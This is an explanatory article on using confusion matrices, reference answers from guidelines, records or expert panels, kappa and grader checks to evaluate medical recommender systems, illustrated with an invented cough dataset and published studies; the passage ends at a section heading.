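# Using confusion matrices to find symptom and drug errors in medical recommendation systems

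## What a confusion matrix shows about a medical recommender

A clinical recommender is software that proposes a condition, a level of urgency or a treatment for a particular patient. To test one, people run it on a set of cases and compare each proposal with a reference answer from a guideline, an expert panel or the patient's record. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the results. Each row stands for a reference answer, each column for an answer the system gave, and each cell holds the number of cases with that combination. These tables go back to studies of human hearing, and they are called confusion matrices because they show which answers a listener or a program confuses with which others.

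### From symptoms to a drug

A complete recommender takes symptoms or a patient record and selects a condition, then how soon the patient needs care, then a drug. Many systems cover only part of this. *CLIN-LLM* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes from symptoms to treatment. It takes a free-text description of symptoms together with temperature, heart rate and blood oxygen, and computes a probability for each of 24 conditions. It repeats the calculation many times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results vary too much, it stops and flags the case for an expert, which happened in 18% of cases. Otherwise it turns the chosen condition into a search query, retrieves similar exchanges from about 260,000 doctor–patient dialogues, and passes them with the symptoms to a language model that writes a treatment recommendation. Fixed rules then screen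 the recommendation for misuse of antibiotics and for drugs that interact badly.

In a design like this, an early mistake carries into later steps. If the first step labels heart failure as pneumonia, the search retrieves conversations about pneumonia, and the system bases its treatment text on them. The interaction check compares drugs with one another, so an antibiotic suited to pneumonia could pass it even though the patient has heart failure.

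Three kinds of software do this work. The first, a classifier trained on symptom descriptions, learns which words go with which condition and can answer only from a fixed list. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, trained several on a public set of 1,200 short first-person descriptions, 50 for each of 24 conditions, and kept 240 for testing. A model with nine billion parameters got 95.4% right. A simple linear classifier using word frequencies got 98.75%, in under a millisecond per case on a laptop. These scores are high, but the test was easy. The descriptions average 31 words, and Ahmed does not assume that real patients wrote them. CLIN-LLM learned its 24 conditions from the same set.

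Models trained on hospital prescriptions start at a later step, taking the diagnoses, procedures and earlier admissions in a patient's record and returning a set of drugs. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) says this set should closely match the drugs the patient actually received. *ARMED* (2026) uses 462,084 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records, with 390 drug labels and an average of 12.4 labels per admission. Matching an old prescription is only a stand-in for good prescribing, and *GRAIN* (2026), which presents another model of this type, warns that such agreement may carry existing prescribing biases. A patient on twelve drugs also does not fit into a single cell of a confusion matrix, so these systems need a table of a different design.

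Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can attempt every step in the chain. They answer in free text, so a tester has to decide which phrasings mean the same thing before counting the answers.

One such system, a chatbot named Doctronic, already renews prescriptions online in Utah. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were reviewing every refill order during the first phase and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By October, the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

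The 2026 review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* includes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians using diagnostic software chose its top diagnosis 60.9% of the time. They could see the software's output when they chose, so the figure measures agreement and is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### The table and its scores

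Take an invented example, which later sections use again. A recommender assesses 200 patients with a cough, and doctors have established what each patient really had: a viral infection in 120 cases, pneumonia in 50, heart failure in 30. (Heart failure can cause a cough because fluid backs up into the lungs.) The counts, all invented, are these:

| Correct answer | System: viral infection | System: pneumonia | System: heart failure | Row total |
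|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 108 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Pneumonia | 8 | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| Heart failure | 3 | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| Column total | 119 | 59 | 22 | 200 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal, and everything off it is an error. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layout, where M[i, j] is the number of cases from category i that the system put in category j. Some publications swap the rows and columns, so the labels are worth checking before reading any such table.

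Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total, which here is (108 + 40 + 18) / 200 = 166 / 200, or 83%. The other common scores are calculated for one condition at a time.

- Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of patients with a condition whom the system puts in that category. For heart failure it is 18 of 30.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system keeps out of the category. There are 170 patients without heart failure, and the system wrongly gave that label to four of them, which leaves 166 of 170.
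- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the system's answers in a category that are correct. The system answered "heart failure" 22 times and was right 18 times.

For the invented cough patients the full set is:

| Condition | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 108/120 = 90% | 69/80 = 86% | 108/119 = 91% |
| Pneumonia | 40/50 = 80% | 131/150 = 87% | 40/59 = 68% |
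| Heart failure | 18/30 = 60% | 166/170 = 98% | 18/22 = 82% |

Sensitivity means little without specificity, because a system can raise its sensitivity by naming the condition more often. Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, gave four AI systems the details of 200 breathless patients from an Athens hospital, 100 with heart failure and 100 with lung disease. The May 2026 version of ChatGPT named heart failure as the first diagnosis for 84 of the patients who had it and 30 of those with lung disease. When the researchers accepted heart failure anywhere among its top three diagnoses, the counts rose to 96 and 85.

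### What 83% leaves out

Accuracy treats the 34 errors in the cough table as alike, and they differ a good deal. Ten patients with a viral infection would get an antibiotic for a pneumonia they do not have. Ten with pneumonia would go without one, because the system put eight of them down as viral infections and two as heart failure. The system missed 12 of the 30 heart failures, and it called nine of those 12 pneumonia. Those nine patients would get an antibiotic when they need treatment for heart failure, such as a diuretic to clear the fluid, and the recommendation would look perfectly reasonable to anyone who trusted the label. (How much worse this is than a needless antibiotic is a matter of harm weights, which come later.)

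The most common condition also raises the accuracy score. Viral infections account for 108 of the 166 correct answers, and a program that answered "viral infection" for every cough would be 60% accurate without finding any cases of pneumonia or heart failure. Terven and colleagues give an extreme example in which 99% of cases are negative, so a classifier that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

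Doctors also mistake heart failure for pneumonia. In *Antimicrobial Therapy for Pneumonia or Fluid Overload?*, Mbadugha, Surani and colleagues (2021) write that patients who have heart failure or excess fluid, but no clinical symptoms of pneumonia, often receive antimicrobial drugs for pneumonia.

The largest count of doubtful pneumonia diagnoses here comes from *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (Gupta, Flanders and colleagues, 2024), which examined the records of 17,290 adults treated for pneumonia at 48 Michigan hospitals. Of these patients, 2,079 (12.0%) had fewer than two signs or symptoms of pneumonia or no chest imaging to support the diagnosis. Among them, 152 had a recorded flare-up of heart failure. The researchers name delayed treatment of heart failure as one possible harm, along with the effects of needless antibiotics. Their evidence on the antibiotics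 is weak. Doctors recorded side effects in 2.1% of misdiagnosed patients who took them for more than three days and in 0.4% of those who stopped sooner, but the 0.4% is one patient, and deaths and readmissions did not differ.

### Dividing by rows and by columns

Raw counts are hard to compare across conditions of different frequency, so people usually turn them into percentages, and here it is easy to go wrong. The nine heart failure patients in the pneumonia column are 30% of the 30 patients with heart failure. They are 15% of the 59 patients whom the system called pneumonia, and 4.5% of all 200. Erbani, Portier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices*, write the three operations as probabilities:

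- Dividing by the row total gives P(system's answer is j, given that the correct answer is i).
- Dividing by the column total gives P(correct answer is i, given that the system's answer is j).
- Dividing by the grand total gives P(correct answer is i and system's answer is j).

The standard Python function for the table, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.confusion matrix*, has a setting for each, and returns plain counts if the user picks none.

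Row percentages show how often the system gives each answer for patients with a particular condition, such as heart failure. The row percentages on the diagonal are the sensitivities. Column percentages show how often patients given a particular answer have each condition, which helps a doctor decide whether to believe that answer. The column percentages on the diagonal are the precisions. A doctor who accepts the answer "pneumonia" from the invented recommender should expect to be wrong about one time in three. About one in seven patients given that answer will have heart failure.

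Precision and sensitivity can differ sharply in real systems. *Using deep learning systems for diagnosing common skin lesions in sexual health* compared software with clinicians on how soon a patient should come to the clinic. Based on its five most likely diagnoses, the software advised every urgent patient to come within 24 hours, a sensitivity of 100%. Only 59.5% of the patients who got that advice were urgent (the precision), so the clinic would have had many unnecessary visits. Based on the top diagnosis alone, precision rose to 80.5% and sensitivity fell to 85%. Reporting only one of these measures would have made one setting look much better than the other.

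The Michigan figure of 12.0% is a column percentage. Gupta and colleagues started with patients whom doctors had treated for pneumonia, who make up the pneumonia column in a table of the doctors' diagnoses, and counted how many had been misdiagnosed. Because the sample included only these patients, it cannot be used to estimate how many pneumonia cases the same hospitals missed.

Row percentages are useful because they stay roughly the same when the mix of patients changes, as Erbani and colleagues point out. Doubling the number of heart failure patients, for example, roughly doubles every cell in that row. Column percentages and accuracy change with the mix. Suppose the invented recommender is used on a hospital ward where, of 200 coughing patients, 60 have a viral infection, 50 have pneumonia and 90 have heart failure, and it treats each group as before. The pneumonia column now holds 5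 + 40 + 27 = 72 patients, and precision for pneumonia drops from 68% to 56%. Accuracy drops from 83% to 74%. But row percentages stay steady only if the patients within each group stay similar. A ward whose heart failure patients were sicker, and so easier to recognise, would have a different heart failure row.

The Athens study shows how much precision can depend on how common a disease is. ChatGPT's first diagnosis was heart failure for 84 of the 100 patients who had it and for 30 of the 100 who had lung disease, which gives a precision of 84 out of 114, or 74%. Zakynthinos and colleagues warn that this figure holds only for their sample, which they deliberately chose so that half the patients had heart failure. If only 100 of 1,000 breathless patients had heart failure and ChatGPT diagnosed each group at the same rates, it would name heart failure correctly in 84 patients and wrongly in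 270, for a precision of 24%.

### Why the cells should be public

A safety reviewer can use the score to quickly compare versions of a system on the same cases. The reviewer also wants to see the error cells, because each one shows which group of patients got a particular wrong answer, and therefore which treatment they would wrongly get or go without.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) sets a minimum reporting standard for studies that test diagnostic AI, developed through a consensus process with more than 240 participants. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has one item for a table comparing the system's results with the reference answers and another for accuracy estimates with their margins of error.

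Many studies have published less than that. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* rebuilt missing tables from the sensitivity, the specificity and the numbers of children with and without the diagnosis, but for many of the tests it found too few figures to do even this. The method recovers the whole table when there are two categories, but it can fail when there are three. In the cough table, the row totals and the sensitivity and specificity for all three conditions still allow anywhere from 7 to 11 heart failure cases to have been called pneumonia. With only the row totals and the 83%, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

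## Fixing the correct answers with guidelines, expert panels or records

The reference answer determines which row of the confusion matrix a case goes into. A wrong answer puts the case in the wrong row, so a good recommendation can count as an error or a bad one as correct. Testers take reference answers from three places: a clinical guideline turned into explicit rules, a panel of clinicians who judge each case separately, or the diagnosis or prescription in the patient's record. Many studies combine these, for example by asking a panel to apply a guideline.

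### Guidelines turned into rules

A guideline works well as a reference when the facts of a case lead to one definite answer, because anyone can check the rule and two testers who apply it should get the same answer. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia* (Ucdal, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2025) used 30 fictional patients with cholesterol problems and 140 questions about their care. Three independent cardiologists agreed on the correct answers in advance, using European guidelines. These guidelines set LDL cholesterol targets of below 55 mg/dL for patients at very high risk of heart and artery disease, below 70 for those at high risk and below 100 for those at moderate risk. They also set the order of drugs, starting with a statin at the highest dose the patient tolerates.

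Three language models (Claude 3, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2) answered 91% of the questions correctly, and three professors answered 72%. Much of the gap may be due to recall of the guidelines. They may have been in the models' training data, while the professors worked from memory, without the guideline apps and risk calculators that doctors normally use. Of the professors' 48 wrong answers, 28 were cholesterol targets, often an older threshold instead of the current 55. A professor with the guidelines open could have looked those up. The models gave only two wrong targets. Most of the models' errors (14 of 25) were miscalculations of a patient's risk, eight of them for elderly women.

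Blank answers widened the gap too. The professors left 69 of their 420 answers blank, and the study counted a blank as not correct. They got 303 of the 351 questions they answered right, or 86%, against 94% for the models on the same basis. (The professors may have skipped the harder questions, so 86% probably flatters them.)

Strict rules also penalise sensible exceptions. Ucdal and colleagues point out that a professor who chose a looser target may have been considering a patient's frailty or life expectancy, which the scoring did not include. The reference answers also have to change when a guideline changes.

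Some recommendations in a guideline are much firmer than others. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) asked language models whether evidence supported each of 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, was right 94% of the time and made 158 errors. The association grades the evidence behind every recommendation, and most of the errors were on recommendations with weak evidence. Limited data supported 81 of these recommendations and expert opinion supported 20, while only three errors were on recommendations with the best trial evidence. The association also grades the strength of each recommendation, and 115 of the errors were in class 2b, its weak recommendations.

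In 132 of the 158 errors, the model answered "unknown" where the answer key had "yes". Some of these errors may come from a strict key, since a careful doctor might also hesitate to call a weak recommendation "supported". A tester can record the evidence grade beside each reference answer and build separate confusion matrices for strong and weak recommendations, because errors on strong recommendations are much harder to attribute to the key.

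Turning prose into rules introduces errors. The same model's accuracy fell to 56% on questions drawn from guidelines written as ordinary text. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote those questions and their answers. Reviewers agreed with 85% of the samples they checked, so errors in the answer key may explain part of the drop.

### Diagnoses and prescriptions from the record

Records are cheap and plentiful, and they describe real patients. They make the best reference when they include an outcome that needs little interpretation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients. The records showed whether each patient had died or had a complication, so the developers could check every prediction against what happened.

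A recorded diagnosis is a doctor's decision, which may be wrong. In the Michigan hospital records, 12% of the pneumonia diagnoses lacked support, so with those records as the reference, a recommender would score higher by repeating the doctors' mistakes than by avoiding them. Drug models that use past prescriptions as the reference have the same problem.

### Running an expert panel

A panel costs more, but it can judge cases that no guideline covers, and it can overrule the record. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, describe their procedure in unusual detail. Myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow that doctors often treat for years, and the study tested a system that answers questions about a patient's long record, such as whether the patient qualifies for a certain therapy. Their work gives a usable model for other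 panels:

1. Choose the cases before running the system. The researchers sampled 100 patients with a mix of long and short, older and newer records, and gave each patient five questions, which made 500 cases. They kept the ten patients used to develop the system out of the test.
2. Fix what the reviewers may look at. Every question had a cut-off date, and the reviewers ignored anything written after it. Without a cut-off, reviewers could use hindsight that the system does not have.
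3. Have at least two clinicians answer each case separately. Two of four oncologists reviewed each patient, after training on the questions. They could not see each other's answers or the system's, and they could abstain if the record did not support an answer.
4. Measure agreement before anyone discusses the cases. The oncologists agreed directly on 326 of the 500.
5. Send the disagreements to adjudication. A senior haematologist settled 143 cases. The other 31 dropped out, 29 of them because both oncologists had abstained.
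6. Freeze the answers, including any acceptable alternatives, and only then compare them with the system's.

One reviewer is not enough to fix the correct answers. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected X-ray reports written by AI. Of their 369 corrections, 295 came from only one of the three. Some of this is stylistic, but a study with a single radiologist would have found quite different errors depending on who it was. Shared guidelines do not remove the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which three urologists used the same guidelines to judge which of an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations were meaningful. They agreed so little that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist supplied the reference.

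Blinding in the third step guards against anchoring, the tendency to favor an answer one has already seen. A reviewer who first reads "pneumonia" looks for findings that fit it and may never consider heart failure. Agreeing is also less work than building a case for another diagnosis. In a study of mammograms cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A later section gives measurements from an NHS study. Anchoring hides errors in a confusion matrix. If the system calls a heart failure case pneumonia and the reviewer agrees, the case is counted on the diagonal as a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

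Reviewers should write down their own answers before they see the system's, so that its answers cannot influence them. If someone later has to read the system's answers, for instance to decide whether free text matches the reference, the tester can still hide where each answer came from. Ucdal and colleagues gave every response a code and a standard format, so that the scorers could not easily tell the models' answers from the doctors'.

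### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two doctors will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one condition is much more common than the rest. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the patients. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

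Take the 200 invented cough patients again. Suppose that two doctors read the records separately before anyone settled the reference answers, with these invented results:

| Doctor A | Doctor B: viral infection | Doctor B: pneumonia | Doctor B: heart failure | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 111 | 8 | 2 | 121 |
| Pneumonia | 7 | 38 | 4 | 49 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 8 | 21 | 30 |
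| Column total | 119 | 54 | 27 | 200 |

They agree on 111 + 38 + 21 = 170 patients, so p_o is 0.85. For chance agreement, multiply the two doctors' rates for each condition and add the results:

p_e = (121 × 119 + 49 × 54 + 30 × 27) / 200² = 0.446

κ = (0.85 − 0.446) / (1 − 0.446) = 0.73

In the myeloma study, kappa was 0.69 for questions that one document could answer, 0.60 for those that needed several documents or dates, and 0.57 for those that applied a set of criteria to the whole record. The hardest questions therefore had the least certain reference answers. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for medical consultation software, reports a kappa of 0.86 for the core diagnosis. For severity it uses a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of two levels as worse than a disagreement of one and so suits any ordered scale, including urgency.

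Kappa can be low even when reviewers mostly agree. When Moll and colleagues repeated their procedure on American hospital records, the reviewers agreed on 75% of the simplest questions, but kappa was only 0.34. Almost three quarters of the answers were "false", so the reviewers would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance. A report should give the raw agreement next to kappa, or better, the whole table.

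### What a table of two experts adds

Kappa shares accuracy's weakness of treating all disagreements alike. The table shows which conditions the experts confuse. Of the 30 patients whom doctor A diagnosed with heart failure, doctor B diagnosed eight with pneumonia. The recommender also mistook heart failure for pneumonia in nine of the 30 patients with heart failure. Before attributing these errors to the software, a tester should check whether the records contain enough information to tell the two conditions apart. If the doctors had almost never confused them, the nine errors would be much stronger evidence of a fault in the system.

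Neither doctor's answers are the reference, so the tester can't calculate sensitivity from this table and can only report how often the two doctors agree about each condition.

*CaseReportBench* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) includes a real table of this kind. Two specialists marked passages in 138 reports on patients with rare diseases and sorted them under 14 headings, such as breathing or skin. This task is simpler than diagnosis, but the table shows where the specialists disagreed. In the row for breathing, their labels matched 59% of the time, and 32% of the entries had no matching label. Confusion between any two headings was at most 4%. The specialists mostly disagreed about whether to mark a passage, not which heading to put it under, so a clearer rule about what to include would help more than redefining the headings.

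Even a small table is easy to misread. The row for the lymphatic system has a 1.0 in the "none" column, which means that the specialists never agreed, but Zhang and colleagues interpret the 1.0 as perfect agreement.

### Settling disagreements

In the myeloma study, the adjudicator saw both oncologists' answers side by side, with the evidence each had selected, and could pick either answer or write a third. Most of the disagreements were minor. Of the 143 settled cases, 39% had two answers that meant the same thing, and 36% involved a slip that would not have changed a decision. Only 12 of the disagreements (8%) would have led to different care.

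The procedure has two weaknesses. First, the same haematologist drafted the questions and settled every disagreement, and nobody reviewed those rulings, so one person's errors could end up in the reference answers. Second, the researchers dropped the cases in which both oncologists abstained. That is reasonable for scoring, but in daily use a system will also be given patient records with too little information for an answer, and it should say so. A tester could keep such cases and give them their own row in the confusion matrix, labelled "not enough information".

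Written rules make adjudication more consistent. Reviewers for *MedConsultBench* disagreed over whether certain facts, such as smoking history in pneumonia, were essential or supporting. Under the rule, a disputed fact counted as essential if a guideline explicitly listed it.

Some questions have no single right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions of fact, where disagreement means somebody is wrong, from questions of judgment, where experts can reasonably differ. The adjudicator picks one answer to a question of fact, but the panel should keep the whole range of answers it considers defensible for a question of judgment. The system is then tested on whether its answer falls within that range.

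When a record supports more than one reasonable diagnosis, the tester can build the confusion matrix twice. Suppose the panel decides that pneumonia was a reasonable reading of the records for four of the nine invented heart failure patients the system labeled as having pneumonia. The strict table counts all nine as errors and gives an accuracy of 83%. The lenient table accepts the four, leaving five of these errors and raising accuracy to 85%. Readers need to know if the decision about the system depends on which table is used. The panel has to set the range of acceptable diagnoses before seeing the system's answers, or those answers will anchor its judgment again and it will widen the range to fit them.

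### Checking the reference itself

A careful panel still makes mistakes. After one run of the myeloma system, the senior haematologist went back over all 115 answers that differed from the reference, and sorted them as follows:

| Finding on review | Cases |
|---|---|
| Clinically significant error by the system | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error by the system | 24 |
| Partly correct answer | 6 |
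| Acceptable or ambiguous: both answers defensible | 39 |
| Annotation error: system right, reference wrong | 11 |
| Technical failure | 2 |
| Total | 115 |

The reference was wrong in 11 cases, and the record supported both answers in another 39. These 50 cases made up 43% of the apparent errors. Among the most complex questions, half of the differences (18 of 36) were acceptable or ambiguous. A second doctor, working blind, re-sorted a sample of 46 and mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.67.

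Moving those 50 cases onto the diagonal would raise the share of complete matches from 354 of 469 (75%) to 404 (86%). This correction can only raise the score, because the haematologist reviewed only the differences. If the system and the oncologists made the same mistake, the case counted as a match and nobody reviewed it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of the agreements, with reviewers who do not know what the system answered.

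The review also found that the system made errors about as often as the oncologists had disagreed with each other, in 57 and 64 of the 469 cases respectively. However, 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements. Moll and colleagues add that the comparison may favour the system, because they counted the experts' disagreements before adjudication and the system's errors after it.

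### Testing automated graders

If a recommender picks from a fixed list, a simple program can compare its answers with the reference. Free text is harder to compare, and clinicians cannot read thousands of paragraphs, so testers often use another language model as the grader. It usually follows a rubric, which lists points that a good answer should include or avoid. Errors that the grader misses are not counted in the matrix's error cells, so the grader also needs testing.

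In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested rubric grading by planting errors. They took 500 questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and had OpenAI's o3 model answer them. A second model then inserted errors of 13 types, one at a time, leaving the rest of the answer almost unchanged. Automatic checks removed failed attempts, leaving 1,921 pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 then scored both answers in each pair against the same rubric. If rubric grading works, the original should score higher.

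| Planted error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not urgent enough | 55 | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Critical step left out | 226 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong dosage | 146 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong threshold | 228 | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |
| All 13 types | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |

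A threshold error is a wrong cut-off or target, such as a blood pressure goal of 135/85 instead of 130/80. The grader caught most wrong treatments but few wrong doses or thresholds. Even the 19.9% for dosage overstates how well it detected those errors, because it rated the altered answer higher in 11.6% of pairs, and the researchers could not distinguish the overall dosage result from chance.

The missed errors were serious. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. They all judged that the dosage and threshold errors they saw could change a patient's diagnosis or care, although there were only nine pairs of each type. The rubrics probably missed these errors because a physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should name the right treatment, but not every number that might be wrong in it. If no rubric item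 mentions the dose, a tenfold overdose can score the same as the correct dose. Ties were also the most common result with two other grader models, so a better grader alone may not fix this.

Looking up each claim on the web helped when Farrow and colleagues tried it on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The search-based checker selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs, and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody had established how many of those claims were wrong. Doses and thresholds are numbers, so a tester who has turned the guideline into rules can often check them with ordinary software instead of a language model.

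Like accuracy, a grader's agreement with clinicians can mislead when unsafe answers are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 answers, five of them unsafe. A grader that passes everything agrees with the clinicians on 95 answers, and so does one that catches all five unsafe answers but wrongly flags five safe ones. In one evaluation of software for children's care, language models grading answers with a simple pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

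A grader therefore needs its own two-by-two table, with clinicians' verdicts in the rows and the grader's in the columns. The clinicians should judge the same answers without seeing the grader's scores, and the tester should decide beforehand how many missed errors are too many. The grader's model and instructions must then stay fixed. In an audit of three commercial programs that write medical notes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

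## Finding which conditions the system confuses

A table for three conditions has six error cells, and a reader can take them in at a glance. A table for 24 conditions has 552, most of them empty, so it helps to work through them in a fixed order:

1. List the error cells from largest to smallest. Add any pair of conditions that clinicians consider dangerous to mix up, however small its count.
2. Set each cell beside its mirror image (A labelled as B, beside B labelled as A), to see whether the confusion runs one way.
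3. Group related conditions and build a smaller table of the groups.
4. Open the cases behind the largest and most dangerous cells and read them.

Mirror-image cells should be compared as shares of their rows, because the rows can have different totals. In the invented cough table, the system labelled 8% of viral infections as pneumonia (10 of 120) and 16% of pneumonias as viral infections (8 of 50). Pneumonia patients were therefore about twice as likely to get the other condition's label, even though fewer of them were mislabelled this way. For heart failure and pneumonia, the confusion runs mostly one way, with the system labelling 30% of heart failure patients as having pneumonia and 4% of pneumonia patients as having heart failure.

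If a system mistakes one condition for another but not the reverse, this suggests that it favours one answer. Mistakes in both directions suggest that it can't tell the conditions apart. Errors spread thinly over many cells are harder to act on than a few recurring pairs. *CardioVascBench* (2026), a test built from Chinese heart patients' records, found scattered errors in a general model and a narrower set in a medical model, which repeatedly confused related conditions. The paper suggests using these pairs to decide which cases physicians should review.

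### Eleven errors among 24 conditions

Ahmed lists every error that the nine-billion-parameter model made on the 240 test descriptions, with a guess at the symptoms behind it:

| Correct answer | System's answer | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue | Chicken pox | Rash with fever |
| Dengue | Typhoid | Fever, abdominal symptoms |
| Typhoid | Dengue | Fever, headache, body aches |
| Cervical spondylosis (worn neck joints) | Dengue | Neck and body aches |
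| Fungal infection | Dengue | Rash, otherwise unclear |
| Allergy | Dengue | None clear |
| Psoriasis | Chicken pox | Itchy rash |
| Peptic ulcer | Acid reflux | Burning in the upper abdomen |
| Urinary tract infection | Diabetes | Frequent urination |
| Hypertension | Diabetes | Fatigue, dizziness, blurred vision |
| Hypertension | Drug reaction | None clear |

Sorting the error cells by size does not help here, because each contains only one error. The column totals are more useful. The model answered "dengue" 12 times and was wrong four times, which makes dengue its least reliable answer. If 11 wrong answers were spread at random among 24 conditions, the chance that at least one condition would receive four or more is about 2%. Dengue and typhoid are the only pair with errors in both directions. The model mistook one dengue patient for a typhoid patient and one typhoid patient for a dengue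 patient. Two cases are weak evidence, but the pair matters because typhoid needs antibiotics and dengue, a viral disease, does not.

Ahmed sorts the conditions into four groups. Counting the 240 cases by group gives this table:

| Correct group | System: infections with fever | System: skin | System: digestive | System: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections with fever | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
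| Skin | 2 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Digestive | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87 | 90 |

Grouping the diseases moves six of the 11 errors onto the diagonal, because in those cases the model picked the wrong disease from the right group. In four of the other five, the model predicted a feverish infection for a patient whose disease was in another group. It never placed a patient who had a feverish infection in a different group. This one-way pattern was hard to see among the 552 cells before grouping.

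In *Symptoms are known by their companies*, Tiwari, Saha and colleagues (2022) used a confusion matrix to show only the failed diagnoses of a program that questions patients, with diseases combined into groups. The diagonal shows how often the program chose the wrong disease from the right group. They attribute these errors mainly to shared symptoms.

The choice of groups changes the result. In the table above, psoriasis mistaken for chicken pox counts as an error between groups, though both cause an itchy rash. Conditions can also be grouped by ICD-10, the international coding system for diseases. *H-DDx* (2025) uses the ICD-10 hierarchy to give partial credit for a wrong diagnosis that is close to the right one. This can mislead when the concern is safety. Pneumonia is listed under respiratory diseases and heart failure under circulatory diseases, so the two are far apart even though doctors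 confuse them. Conditions that are close together may need quite different care. Grouping conditions by the treatment they need avoids this problem, because any error between groups then means a wrong treatment.

### How little ten cases per condition can show

The test set had ten cases of each condition, so a single error lowers a condition's sensitivity from 100% to 90%. Ahmed's model got all ten right for 15 conditions, but this doesn't show that it was better at those 15. A model with the same 95.4% chance of being right on every case would, on average, get all ten right for about 15 of the 24 conditions. Even if the model's true sensitivity for a condition were 80%, it would get all ten cases right about one time in nine.

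Hasan and colleagues tested CLIN-LLM on 240 cases from the same set and report that it classified 21 of the 24 conditions perfectly, but the table of scores in their 2025 preprint shows 19. The table gives a sensitivity of 90% for asthma, chicken pox, dengue, impetigo (a bacterial skin infection) and migraine, which makes five errors. Five errors spread at random would also leave about 19 conditions perfect. In the version published in August 2026, they repeat the figure of 21 and name asthma and hypertension as one of the confused pairs. Hypertension has perfect sensitivity and perfect precision in the preprint's table, so the system cannot have mistaken either condition for the other. Anyone with the raw counts could quickly check which conditions were confused.

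Both studies also used their test cases during development. Ahmed scored the model on them after each of five rounds of training and kept the version with the highest score, from round four. This favours a version that happens to suit those 240 cases, so the score is probably a little too high. The effect on accuracy was probably small, since the model also scored 95.4% after round five. Hasan and colleagues also used their 240 cases to set the threshold for flagging uncertain answers. A tester can avoid the problem by splitting the data into three parts and using the third only once, at the end.

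The simple word-frequency classifier had no such help, because Ahmed tuned it on the training cases alone. It still made three errors to the large model's 11. At least eight of the descriptions that the large model got wrong therefore contained enough for a word count to find the right answer, and shared symptoms can't fully explain those eight. (The word count may have been picking up habits of phrasing in this particular dataset that real patients would not share.)

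Nobody can now find out what went wrong in the 11 cases, because Ahmed did not save the model's answer to each description. That leaves no answers to read in step four. The overlaps in the table are Ahmed's interpretation, drafted with the help of AI, and no clinician reviewed them. "Neck and body aches" is a reasonable guess about why the model answered dengue for a patient with worn neck joints, but the description may not have mentioned body aches. Saving every answer would have taken almost no effort and would have allowed a proper case-by-case comparison of the two models.

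### Three causes of a misread symptom

When a reviewer does open a case, the error usually has one of three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

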